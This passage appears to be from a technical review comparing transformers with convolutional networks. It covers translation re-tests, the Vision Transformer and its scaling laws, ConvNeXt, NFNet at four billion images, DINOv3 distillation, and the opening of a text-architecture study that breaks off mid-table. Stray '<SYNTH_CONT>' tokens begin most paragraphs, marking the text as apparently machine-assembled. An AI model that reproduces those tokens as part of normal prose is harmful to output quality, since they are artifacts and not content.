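Two years later, a Google team failed to reproduce the result in its own software. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-implemented dozens of published changes to the transformer and trained them all with the same settings. On English-German translation, the transformer scored 26.6 on the validation set, lightweight convolution 24.7 and dynamic convolution 17.0.

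Fedus and colleagues did not tune the individual variants, because they thought a useful improvement should not need it. This probably hurt dynamic convolution in particular, which Wu and colleagues had found sensitive. Their training failed completely when they left out the softmax. The inventors of six of the re-tested changes also checked the code and found it correct. Most likely, dynamic convolutions can match self-attention with careful training but tolerate a change of recipe much less well. That is an advantage of the transformer for someone who has to choose a design and lacks the resources to tune it.

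The same experiments included a transformer whose attention weights start out random and do not depend on the words. It scored 26.4, 0.2 below the original. After pre-training on general text, however, it scored 54 on a set of language-understanding tasks where the standard transformer scored 72. A network can therefore translate well with little comparison between words in the same sentence, perhaps because attention to the source sentence already provides much of the information it needs.

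### Dividing up the 2017 gain

The big transformer beat ConvS2S by 3.2 points. The base transformer beat it by 2.1, and the big model's larger network and longer training added the other 1.1. In Domhan's English-German experiment, replacing convolution with self-attention while keeping everything else the same added 0.7 points. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, self-attention added 1.0 over a narrow convolution and 0.5 or less over wide ones. On that evidence, self-attention within each sentence supplied between a quarter and a half of the base transformer's 2.1-point lead. The feed-forward networks, extra attention heads and normalisation supplied most of the rest.

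This split is rough, because the experiments used different test sets and network sizes, and it holds only for English-German. On Latvian-English, self-attention accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Under the fixed settings of Fedus and colleagues, self-attention beat lightweight convolution by 1.9 points.

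## The Vision Transformer of 2020 against large convolutional networks

The transformer overtook the best convolutional networks in machine translation within weeks of their publication, but convolutional networks kept their lead in image recognition for three more years. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) then showed that an almost unmodified transformer, which it named the Vision Transformer (ViT), could match or beat the largest convolutional networks if it first trained on enough images. The belief that transformers scale better than convolutional networks on images comes mainly from this paper.

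### Convolutional networks from 2012 to 2019

Researchers measured progress in these years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest began in 2010 and eventually provided about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A program could name five classes for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed image features and had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%.

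Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, usually known as AlexNet. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes this as the turning point. Nearly all entrants used convolutional networks in the next two years, and the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.7%. Convolution was not new in 2012, and AlexNet also relied on over a million labelled images, a fast program for graphics chips, and dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training.

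Adding layers helped until the networks became too hard to train. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers. The 34-layer network's first guess was wrong for 28.5% of images, compared with 27.9% for the 18-layer network. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. Adding residual connections reduced its error to 25.0%. With the same method they trained networks of up to 152 layers, called ResNets, and a group of these won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

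The main comparison for the Vision Transformer was a much larger ResNet. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) widened a 152-layer ResNet fourfold, to 928 million parameters. They pre-trained it on JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million automatically labelled images, with roughly a fifth of the labels unreliable. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it classified 87.54% of test images correctly on its first guess. Accuracies below use this measure on ImageNet unless noted otherwise.

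### Cutting an image into tokens

The Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats each patch as one token. Each attention head then computes 196² = 38,416 scores in every layer. With one token per pixel (50,176 tokens), it would compute about 2.5 billion, or 65,536 times as many.

A patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, 768 numbers in all. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of the network's width, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16 × 16 kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time. It then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra token that belongs to no patch. The rest of the network is an ordinary transformer encoder, and a classifier predicts the image's class from the extra token's final vector.

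ViT comes in three sizes: Base (12 layers, 86 million parameters), Large (24 layers, 307 million) and Huge (32 layers, 632 million). The name ViT-L/16 means the Large network with patches 16 pixels wide. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches multiplies the number of tokens by 4 and the number of attention scores by 16, but the training compute of ViT-Base rose only about fourfold, from 55 to 224 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). This is because, with so few tokens, the matrix multiplications applied to each token take far more compute than the attention scores.

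Very little in this design reflects that images are two-dimensional. The position vectors start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried encoding rows and columns separately, and encoding relative positions, but neither helped. In a test with five labelled images per class, the original vectors and both alternatives scored about 64%, while a network with no position information scored 61%. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the grid.

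Patches also lose information. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept rising as patches shrank to single pixels. A network trained on all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image scored 84.6%, compared with 82.6% for the same network with 16-pixel patches. That network replaced attention with Mamba, whose compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Their networks with attention used at most 4,096 tokens. The 16-pixel patch is therefore a compromise between detail and compute.

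### The data experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their transformers on three datasets and fine-tuned them all on ImageNet. The datasets were ImageNet itself, with 1.3 million images, its larger parent ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and JFT, with 303 million. They compared the results with ResNets that Kolesnikov and colleagues had trained on the same datasets:

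| Pre-training data | BiT, largest ResNet | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 81.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% | Not trained |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT, 303 million | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

After pre-training on 1.3 million images, the ResNet led the best transformer by 3.4 points, and the Large transformer did worse than the smaller Base one. With 14 million images, the ResNet and the best transformer were nearly level. With 303 million, the Huge transformer was half a point ahead. The comparison slightly favours the ResNet, which was fine-tuned on images 480 pixels wide, while the transformers used 384. When fine-tuned on larger images and with averaged weights, ViT-L/16 reached 87.76% and ViT-H/14 88.55%.

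These three datasets differ in their labels as well as their size. To isolate the effect of size, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the whole set, using the same settings each time. They froze each trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its output, using a few labelled ImageNet pictures per class. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. The order also reversed for a larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152.

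The crossover point also depends on the training recipe. According to *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), a 2021 recipe called DeiT made transformers of this size competitive on ImageNet without a larger dataset. Wang and colleagues give 81.8% for DeiT-Base, which has the same size and patches as ViT-B/16. That is 3.9 points above the 2020 result from the same 1.3 million images, and slightly above the 81.3% of the far larger ResNet. Much of the transformer's weakness on small data in 2020 therefore came from how it was trained. Better recipes can help convolutional networks too, so this comparison doesn't show that transformers are better on small datasets.

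### The compute experiment

The paper's best-known result compares the largest transformers with the best published convolutional networks. The paper measures training compute in TPUv3-core-days, the number of cores used in Google's TPUv3 chips multiplied by the days of training.

| Network | Design | ImageNet accuracy | TPUv3-core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
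| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| BiT | ResNet | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | EfficientNet, a convolutional design | 88.4% | 12,300 |

ViT-H/14 beat BiT by one point with a quarter of the compute, and ViT-L/16 slightly beat it with about a fifteenth. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule, the optimiser and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also affect the compute needed. For example, BiT was trained for 40 passes over JFT, and ViT-H/14 for 14.

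To compare the designs more fairly, they trained 18 networks on JFT themselves: seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five hybrids. In the hybrids, a ResNet-50 processed the image first, and the transformer took its output as tokens. Most networks made 7 passes over the data, and the larger ones 14. All used the Adam optimiser, an unusual choice for ResNets. In a check on two ResNets, Adam scored 0.5 and 0.3 points higher on average than the usual method, so the choice doesn't seem to have handicapped them. A selection of the results, in order of compute:

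| Network | Type | ExaFLOPs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 50 | 77.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 55 | 80.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 96 | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/32 | Hybrid | 106 | 84.9% |
| ViT-L/32 | Transformer | 196 | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50, double width | Convolutional | 199 | 82.1% |
| ResNet-152, double width | Convolutional | 563 | 85.0% |
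| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 783 | 86.3% |
| ResNet-152, double width, 14 passes | Convolutional | 1,126 | 85.6% |
| ViT-L/16, 14 passes | Transformer | 1,567 | 87.1% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-L/16, 14 passes | Hybrid | 1,668 | 87.1% |
| ResNet-200, triple width, 14 passes | Convolutional | 3,306 | 87.2% |
| ViT-H/14, 14 passes | Transformer | 4,262 | 88.1% |

Averaged over five test datasets, the transformers needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. This advantage is clear but much smaller than the factor of fifteen between ViT-L/16 and BiT, most of which probably came from BiT's size and long training.

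The table also gives evidence on whether transformers have the larger scaling exponent. On ImageNet, the ResNets needed 1.7 times as much compute as the transformers to reach 80.7% accuracy, and 2.1 times as much to reach about 87.1%. Interpolating between the measured ResNets gives a ratio of about 2.3 at both 84.4% and 86.3%. The ratio stayed close to two over a nearly thirtyfold range of transformer compute. This fits equal exponents, so the results show that transformers needed less compute for the same accuracy, but not that they have a larger exponent. Seven ResNets are too few to rule out a small difference in exponents.

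Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that the transformers showed no sign of levelling off within the range they tried, and the same was true of the ResNets on ImageNet. From the double-width ResNet-152 at 14 passes to the ResNet-200, compute rose by a factor of 2.9 and errors fell by 11%. From ViT-L/16 at 14 passes to ViT-H/14, compute rose by a factor of 2.7 and errors fell by 7%. The transformer was already closer to the best ImageNet score so far, which may explain its smaller gain. The ResNets did level off sooner in the separate experiment on subsets of JFT, but in that experiment each network stayed the same size while the data grew.

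### Data and inductive bias

Dosovitskiy and colleagues summed up their results as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". On their reading, convolution's built-in assumptions help when images are scarce, but with enough images a network can learn the useful patterns itself and may do better without the assumptions. The data experiment supports this, as does the comparison of five networks by Dai and colleagues.

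The hybrids also trained on all 303 million images, yet their convolutional front end still helped at small sizes. The smallest hybrid scored 84.9% with 106 exaFLOPs of compute, while ViT-L/32 scored 84.4% with 196. The advantage disappeared only in the largest networks, which suggests that a transformer needs enough capacity as well as enough data to do without convolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it disappeared, because they had expected convolution to help at every size.

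In the lowest layers of the trained transformers, some attention heads spread their weight over most of the image, but others drew only on nearby patches, much as a small convolutional kernel does. These local heads were less common in the hybrids, where a ResNet had already combined nearby information. The transformer seems to have learned through large-scale training to use locality where it was useful, without every head being restricted to it.

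The choice of comparison models also limits the result. The compute experiment compared ViT only with ResNets, a 2015 design with a few later changes. The convolutional Noisy Student model came within 0.2 points of ViT-H/14, though it used five times the compute and a different training method. Outside researchers also could not repeat the main experiments exactly, because JFT is private.

### Scaling laws for larger Vision Transformers

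The absence of levelling off invited larger experiments. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, all of them co-authors of the 2020 paper, trained transformers of 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest error that any combination of network size and training length achieved, and fitted a curve to these best results:

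$$E = a\,(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

Here *E* is the error and *C* the compute in TPUv3-core-days. As in the scaling laws above, *b* is the exponent and *c* the floor. The constant *d* flattens the curve at the low end, because even a trivial program gets some answers right. For ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, Zhai and colleagues found

$$E = 0.26\,(C + 0.01)^{-0.35} + 0.09$$

This predicts an error of 20.6% at 10 core-days, 14.2% at 100, 11.3% at 1,000 and 10.0% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 55% of the error above the 9% floor, so the gains shrink, and the last increase lowers the error by only 1.3 points.

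The fitted exponents need the same caution as those for language models. When Zhai and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on ten images per class, they got an exponent of 0.32 and an error floor of 12% for the largest datasets. For ImageNet-21k, with at most 13 million images, the exponent was 0.61 and the floor was 24%. The ImageNet-21k curve is steeper but levels off at twice the error, so its larger exponent doesn't mean that transformers learn better from the smaller dataset.

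The experiments also showed that large transformers need more distinct images to reach their best accuracy. With only 30 million, ViT-L/16 stopped improving at about 27% error, and longer training made it worse. With billions, its error fell to 19%. The smallest transformer did equally well with 30 million images or 3 billion. But the large network learned more from each image. To match its accuracy with ten labelled images per class, the smallest transformer had to process nearly 100 times as many images, counting repeats.

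The largest network, ViT-G/14, set an ImageNet record at the time with 90.45% accuracy. The previous record was 90.2%, set by EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained with Meta Pseudo Labels. EfficientNet-L2 was slightly ahead on a corrected set of ImageNet labels, with 91.02% against 90.81%. Zhai and colleagues took the small gaps on the corrected labels as a sign that ImageNet was close to saturation. The networks differed more on ObjectNet, a test set with objects in unusual positions, where ViT-G/14 scored 70.5%, Noisy Student 68.5% and BiT 58.7%, though BiT had trained on a tenth as many images as ViT-G/14.

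Zhai and colleagues trained no convolutional networks, so their curves can't show which design has the larger exponent. They warned that their conclusions might not hold for other designs or beyond the sizes they studied. The curve also depends on how a designer uses the compute. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) optimises a Vision Transformer's dimensions, such as its width, for each compute budget.

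The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes Vision Transformers as the basis of modern robot vision. Researchers still use convolutional networks alongside them, as in the wastewater study *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026). The textbook repeats the older claim that transformers keep improving with more data in ways that convolutional networks do not, which later experiments tested against stronger convolutional networks.

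## Updated convolutional networks tested again, 2021 to 2026

The convolutional networks that lost to the Vision Transformer in 2020 were mostly ResNets, a design then five years old. From 2021, several groups updated the convolutional networks and ran the comparison again to find out how much of the transformer's lead came from its architecture and how much from the training recipe, data and compute used with it.

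### An old network with a new recipe

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, took a ResNet with 200 layers and at first changed only how they trained it. They added newer methods one at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet after each:

| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-200, standard recipe (90 passes over the data) | 79.0% |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3% |
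| 350 passes over the data | 78.8% |
| Averaged weights | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers in training) | 80.6% |
| RandAugment (random distortions of the training images) | 81.0% |
| Dropout | 80.7% |
| Smaller weight decay | 82.2% |
| Two small design changes | 83.4% |

Training methods supplied 3.2 of the 4.4 points of accuracy gained, but their effects depended on one another. Longer training lowered accuracy through overfitting, and raised it only when combined with other methods that limited overfitting. Dropout also lowered accuracy until weight decay was reduced. A design tested under a single fixed training recipe can therefore look worse than it is.

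Before the design changes, the retrained ResNet-200 scored slightly higher than the 81.8% that a Base-size Vision Transformer had reached with the DeiT recipe. Both were trained on the same 1.3 million images, but the ResNet used images 256 pixels wide instead of 224. New training recipes had raised the scores of both designs by three to four points.

Bello and colleagues noted that a new architecture often comes with a new training recipe and a larger size, which confounds its inventors' comparisons with the published scores of older networks. Operation counts can also be a poor guide to training speed. One of the team's ResNets took 1.8 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B6, an equally accurate convolutional network, yet trained 2.7 times faster on Google's TPUv3 chips, because EfficientNets spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory.

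The training recipe can't explain everything in the 2020 results, because the ResNets needed about twice the compute even where both designs had similar training settings. The remaining gap could have come from the attention layers or from the many other differences between a ResNet and a transformer.

### ConvNeXt, one change at a time

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50, copied the design choices of Swin one after another, except for attention, and compared the results with Swin. Swin is an image transformer that computes attention only inside small windows and shrinks the image in stages, as a ResNet does. From the second row of the table on, every network has the same training recipe, close to those of DeiT and Swin, and each score is an average over three runs.

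| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern recipe, 300 passes instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Layers divided among the stages as in Swin | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolution, width 96 instead of 64 | 80.5% |
| Fourfold widening inside each block | 80.6% |
| Depthwise convolution at the start of the block | 79.9% |
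| Kernel of 7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| GELU instead of ReLU as the nonlinear function | 80.6% |
| One nonlinear function per block | 81.3% |
| One normalisation layer per block | 81.4% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | 81.3% |

Depthwise convolution is the first half of the separable convolution described earlier, and the fourfold widening is the one in a transformer's feed-forward network.

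The original ResNet-50 trailed Swin-T by 5.2 points. The training recipe closed 2.7 points of that gap. The design changes closed the rest and put the resulting convolutional network, ConvNeXt, 0.7 points ahead of Swin-T with about the same number of operations and no attention.

The contribution of each step is less certain than the total gain. The one-point gain from depthwise convolution came partly from extra arithmetic, which raised the total to 5.3 billion operations per image before later steps brought it back to 4.5 billion. The order of the steps also matters, because layer normalisation makes an ordinary ResNet worse and helped here only after the other changes. Widening the kernels helped only up to 7 × 7. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that wider kernels closed part of the gap to self-attention in translation.

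Liu and colleagues chose these changes by ImageNet accuracy and then compared ConvNeXt with Swin on the same score, which slightly favours ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt also led on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. With pre-training on 14 million images, its Base version scored 54.0 to Swin's 53.0 at locating objects in COCO photographs, and 53.1 to 51.7 on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel by object type.

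Those 14 million images are ImageNet-21k, on which the 2020 transformers had nearly caught up with ResNets. At Base size, ConvNeXt gained 2.0 points from them and Swin gained 1.7, which suggests that convolution did not limit ConvNeXt's ability to learn from more data. The largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8%, compared with 85.4% for the largest ResNet of Kolesnikov and colleagues on the same data, and used about a fifth as many operations per image.

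Swin already resembles a convolutional network, so the result may not extend to the plain Vision Transformer. Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts without stages, which keep a 14 × 14 grid of tokens throughout. At three sizes, these scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%. Vision Transformers of the same sizes scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% in earlier papers that had improved the models' training.

Small differences in score between models are easy to create by accident. ConvNeXt-Base led Swin-Base by 0.3 points on images 224 pixels wide, but fine-tuning ConvNeXt-Base on images 384 pixels wide raised its score by 1.3 points.

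### Convolutions at the start of a transformer

Transformers also borrowed from convolutional networks. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021), Xiao, Singh and colleagues suspected that the Vision Transformer was hard to train because of its coarse first step, which cuts the image into patches. They replaced this step with about five ordinary convolutions, most of them 3 × 3, and removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal.

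Training became much less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. The original transformer's accuracy was up to ten points lower with SGD, the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, than with AdamW, which transformers normally need. With the convolutional start, the difference fell below 0.2 points for the larger networks on long training runs. Accuracy also rose by one to two points.

Xiao and colleagues then trained all the networks for 400 passes over ImageNet with the same data augmentation. RegNetY is a convolutional design from 2020. The times are in minutes per pass on eight GPUs.

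| Network | Minutes per pass | ImageNet only | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | 10.7 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| RegNetY, 16 billion operations | 17.9 | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| Transformer with patches, 18 billion | 11.5 | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Transformer with convolutions first, 18 billion | 11.4 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Transformer with patches, 36 billion | 18.8 | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Transformer with convolutions first, 36 billion | 18.6 | 83.2% | 85.8% |

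They concluded that the ordinary Vision Transformer could not beat the best convolutional networks even with 14 million images. Their results support this at the smaller size, but the larger ordinary transformer slightly outperformed the RegNetY with nearly the same training time. The version that began with convolutions clearly outperformed both.

The last two columns also give some support to the view that transformers benefit more from extra data. The larger patch transformer gained 3.1 points from the extra images, the RegNetY gained 0.7 and the ResNet gained nothing. ConvNeXt's gain of 2.0 points a year later suggests that the difference came more from particular convolutional designs than from convolution itself. Part of the transformer's gain reflects how badly it did on the small dataset.

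In 2020, adding convolutions had helped smaller transformers but not the largest ones. Those hybrids put about 40 convolutional layers in front of the transformer. Xiao and colleagues used five to seven, and their hybrids kept the advantage at every size they tested. The advantage remained in preliminary runs with twice as many operations, but the training error sometimes jumped unexpectedly.

### Four billion images

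None of these comparisons with transformers used more than 14 million images, while the strongest claims for the Vision Transformer concerned datasets of hundreds of millions or more. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a convolutional network at that scale. They used NFNet, a convolutional design without normalisation layers that three of them had helped to publish in 2021, and did not change it.

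The researchers trained NFNets of several depths and widths on JFT-4B, a larger version of Google's private JFT collection with about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes. Training lasted between a quarter of a pass and eight passes over the data, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each length. The runs used between 400 and 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4, the generation after the chip used in the 2020 experiments.

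The convolutional networks' loss on 130,000 held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew 275-fold, with no sign of levelling off. The best results came from increasing the size of the network and the number of passes through the training data at the same rate, as researchers had already found for transformer language models. However, Smith and colleagues gave no exponent and trained no transformers on the same images, so we can't tell from these results which design has the larger exponent.

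The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet for 50 passes. The largest, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% accuracy after pretraining for eight passes over JFT-4B, and 90.4% when they added repeated augmentation, which trains on several differently altered copies of each image. The best NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8%.

For comparison, Smith and colleagues used three Vision Transformers from earlier papers. Two are from Zhai and colleagues, and the third is SoViT, whose proportions *Getting ViT in Shape* had optimised. All three had trained on a version of JFT with about 3 billion images. That training used TPU-v3 chips, so Smith and colleagues measured the models' training speed on TPU-v4 and estimated how many hours they would have needed on it.

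| Network | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core hours | TPU-v3 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3%, or 90.4% | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) | Over 500,000 |

At roughly equal compute, the convolutional network and the transformers scored the same. In 2020, transformers had a twofold compute advantage over ResNets. The absence of that advantage here suggests that much of it came from comparing transformers with an old convolutional design. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair evaluation.

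"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" compares NFNets with transformer scores from other papers, which used different training recipes and a slightly different dataset, so the two designs were not trained side by side. Its compute figures for the NFNets are also rough, estimated by eye from typical training speeds.

The comparison also depends on the chip. DeepMind had optimised NFNets for TPU-v4, where the NFNet needed 8% fewer hours than ViT-g/14 and 15% fewer than SoViT. On TPU-v3, ViT-g/14 needed 16% fewer hours than the NFNet, and SoViT needed 8% fewer. (The paper prints the NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250 hours, evidently a misprint for 250,000.) An efficiency lead of this size therefore depends on the combination of network, software and chip.

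With equal compute, the convolutional network processed about 32 billion images, counting repeats, in eight passes over JFT-4B, while the transformer ViT-g/14 processed 16 billion, according to *Getting ViT in Shape*. On these figures, the transformer would be the better choice for a laboratory short of images rather than chips.

No NFNet trained for longer than 110,000 hours, so there is no convolutional counterpart to ViT-G/14, which trained for 280,000. The extra compute brought little improvement on ImageNet, where all four networks score within 0.25 points of each other. But ImageNet is a poor test of differences at this level, because scores on it already looked close to saturation.

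### Reuse, self-supervision and size

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that transformers may have a practical advantage, since similar components can handle both images and text. SoViT, for example, scored 90.3% on ImageNet, and the same design also worked for writing captions, answering questions about pictures and outlining objects. When paired with a text network trained to match its outputs, it sorted ImageNet pictures by class name with 82.2% accuracy, without fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. These results show that the transformer is convenient to reuse, but the SoViT paper did not test a convolutional network of similar size on the same tasks.

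Transformers have also grown much larger. *Getting ViT in Shape* mentions one with 4 billion parameters that scored 90.9% on ImageNet, and another with 22 billion parameters. And they suit self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from images without labels. One popular method hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in, which is simple with a transformer because it already treats the image as a list of patches.

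In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta used self-supervision to train a large transformer with 7 billion parameters. During training, a student network sees altered views of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision models on ultrasound images.

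In transformers above about 300 million parameters, long training made the vectors for individual image patches less useful for tasks such as outlining objects. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with a technique called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between these vectors close to those in a reference version of the network.

Siméoni and colleagues then froze the 7-billion-parameter network and trained only small task-specific parts on top. It set records in object detection and in labelling pixels, where it scored 63.0 on ADE20K, beating systems fine-tuned for those tasks. On classifying whole images, it was about level with the best networks trained on pictures and captions. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor summary of what the largest transformers add. The researchers did not train a convolutional network of that size, so their result doesn't show whether attention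 was necessary.

They did train ConvNeXts to imitate the large transformer, a technique called distillation. The ConvNeXt-Large has 198 million parameters, about one thirty-fifth as many as its teacher. The table compares it with the ConvNeXt-Large that Liu and colleagues had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k:

| Test | Trained on labels | Trained to imitate DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrected labels, 256 pixels | 89.6% | 88.9% |
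| ImageNet, corrected labels, 512 pixels | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 58.4% | 81.3% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| ADE20K, labelling pixels | 33.3 | 47.8 |
| NYU, error in estimating distance (lower is better) | 0.567 | 0.403 |

Since the architecture is the same in both columns, the differences come from training. The 22.9-point difference on ImageNet-R is far larger than any gap between ConvNeXt and Swin. A convolutional network can evidently represent much of what the transformer learned, but this doesn't show that it could have learned the same things without a transformer teacher.

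The ADE20K row measures frozen networks, so it makes the label-trained network look weaker than it is. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-Large on the same task, it scored 53.7. Pre-training without labels mainly helps when a network is used frozen.

### When the training data match

Two recent studies controlled for pre-training or training data on tasks far from ImageNet. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) had networks identify cell types in microscope pictures. An earlier study on the same collection, LIVECell, had reported a large advantage for convolutional networks, which Graemer and Di Caprio suspected came from unequal pre-training. They trained six networks three times each, with the same optimiser and image distortions, and kept all cells from any one picture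 in either the training set or the test set. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the cell types so that rare types count as much as common ones.

Without pre-training, the convolutional network EfficientNet-B5 scored 85.1 and the transformer ViT-B/16 scored 84.8. Pre-training raised their scores by 4.3 and 3.4 points. The best pre-trained convolutional network scored 89.3 and the best pre-trained transformer 89.2. Patch size mattered more than the choice between the two designs. Cutting images into patches of 8 pixels instead of 16 raised a small transformer's score by 1.3 points, though it took four times the arithmetic. The strongest compact network, a small EfficientNet trained to imitate three larger ones, scored 90.6, more than any of the six networks on its own.

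Three runs are too few to prove that the two designs are equal, and Graemer and Di Caprio did not claim it. The starting weights also differed, since two of the transformers had been pre-trained with DINO, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3. Still, the result weakens the claim that convolutional networks have a large advantage on these images.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 1,038 networks on sorting everyday objects into 12 categories from pictures that showed them as scattered fragments along their outlines. Most of the networks did poorly. Fifty people did the same task. Across all the networks, accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of training data (r = 0.81) and much less with compute per image (r = 0.33). In a regression that included data, compute and architecture, architecture was the weakest predictor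 of accuracy.

That analysis can't fully separate the causes, because networks trained on more images also tend to be larger and to be trained by different methods. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore ran another comparison limited to networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and the transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

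A possible exception is that convolutional networks have a slight advantage in joining up outlines when both designs learn from the same small dataset. Like people, the networks recognised objects more easily from short lines that follow the outline than from dots. On average, lines helped the convolutional networks by 10.1 points and the transformers by 7.8. Lonnqvist and colleagues called the two comparable because the difference (p = 0.016) missed their threshold of 0.01, but it would pass the more common threshold of 0.05.

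## Pre-training on text: ten architectures trained at several sizes

On images, convolutional networks caught up with transformers once researchers updated their design and training, but they did not catch up in the broadest test of the same kind on text. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 networks of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The convolutional networks nearly matched the transformer in pre-training at the smallest size but were well behind it at the largest.

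### The experiment

All the networks share the encoder-decoder layout of T5, a Google transformer. Tay and colleagues pre-trained each one for 524,288 steps on C4, a large collection of English web text, with the same code, optimiser and vocabulary. In T5's pre-training task, the network fills in short runs of words missing from a text. Tay and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for 100,000 steps on a mixture of tasks from GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. GLUE and SuperGLUE contain short tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. SQuAD contains questions about passages of text.

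Log perplexity, the loss on unseen text, measures pre-training quality. A loss of 1.49 is a perplexity of 4.4, which means the network is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.75 is a perplexity of 5.8. The paper prints the loss with a minus sign, which the tables here omit, so lower is better in them.

Two of the designs replace self-attention with convolutions that Wu and colleagues developed for translation, one lightweight and one dynamic. The next table compares the transformer with lightweight convolution, which did better than dynamic convolution at large sizes. Each cell gives the transformer's figure first. Compute is for one pass through the network, in the paper's own units.

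| Size | Parameters (millions) | Compute | Pre-training loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
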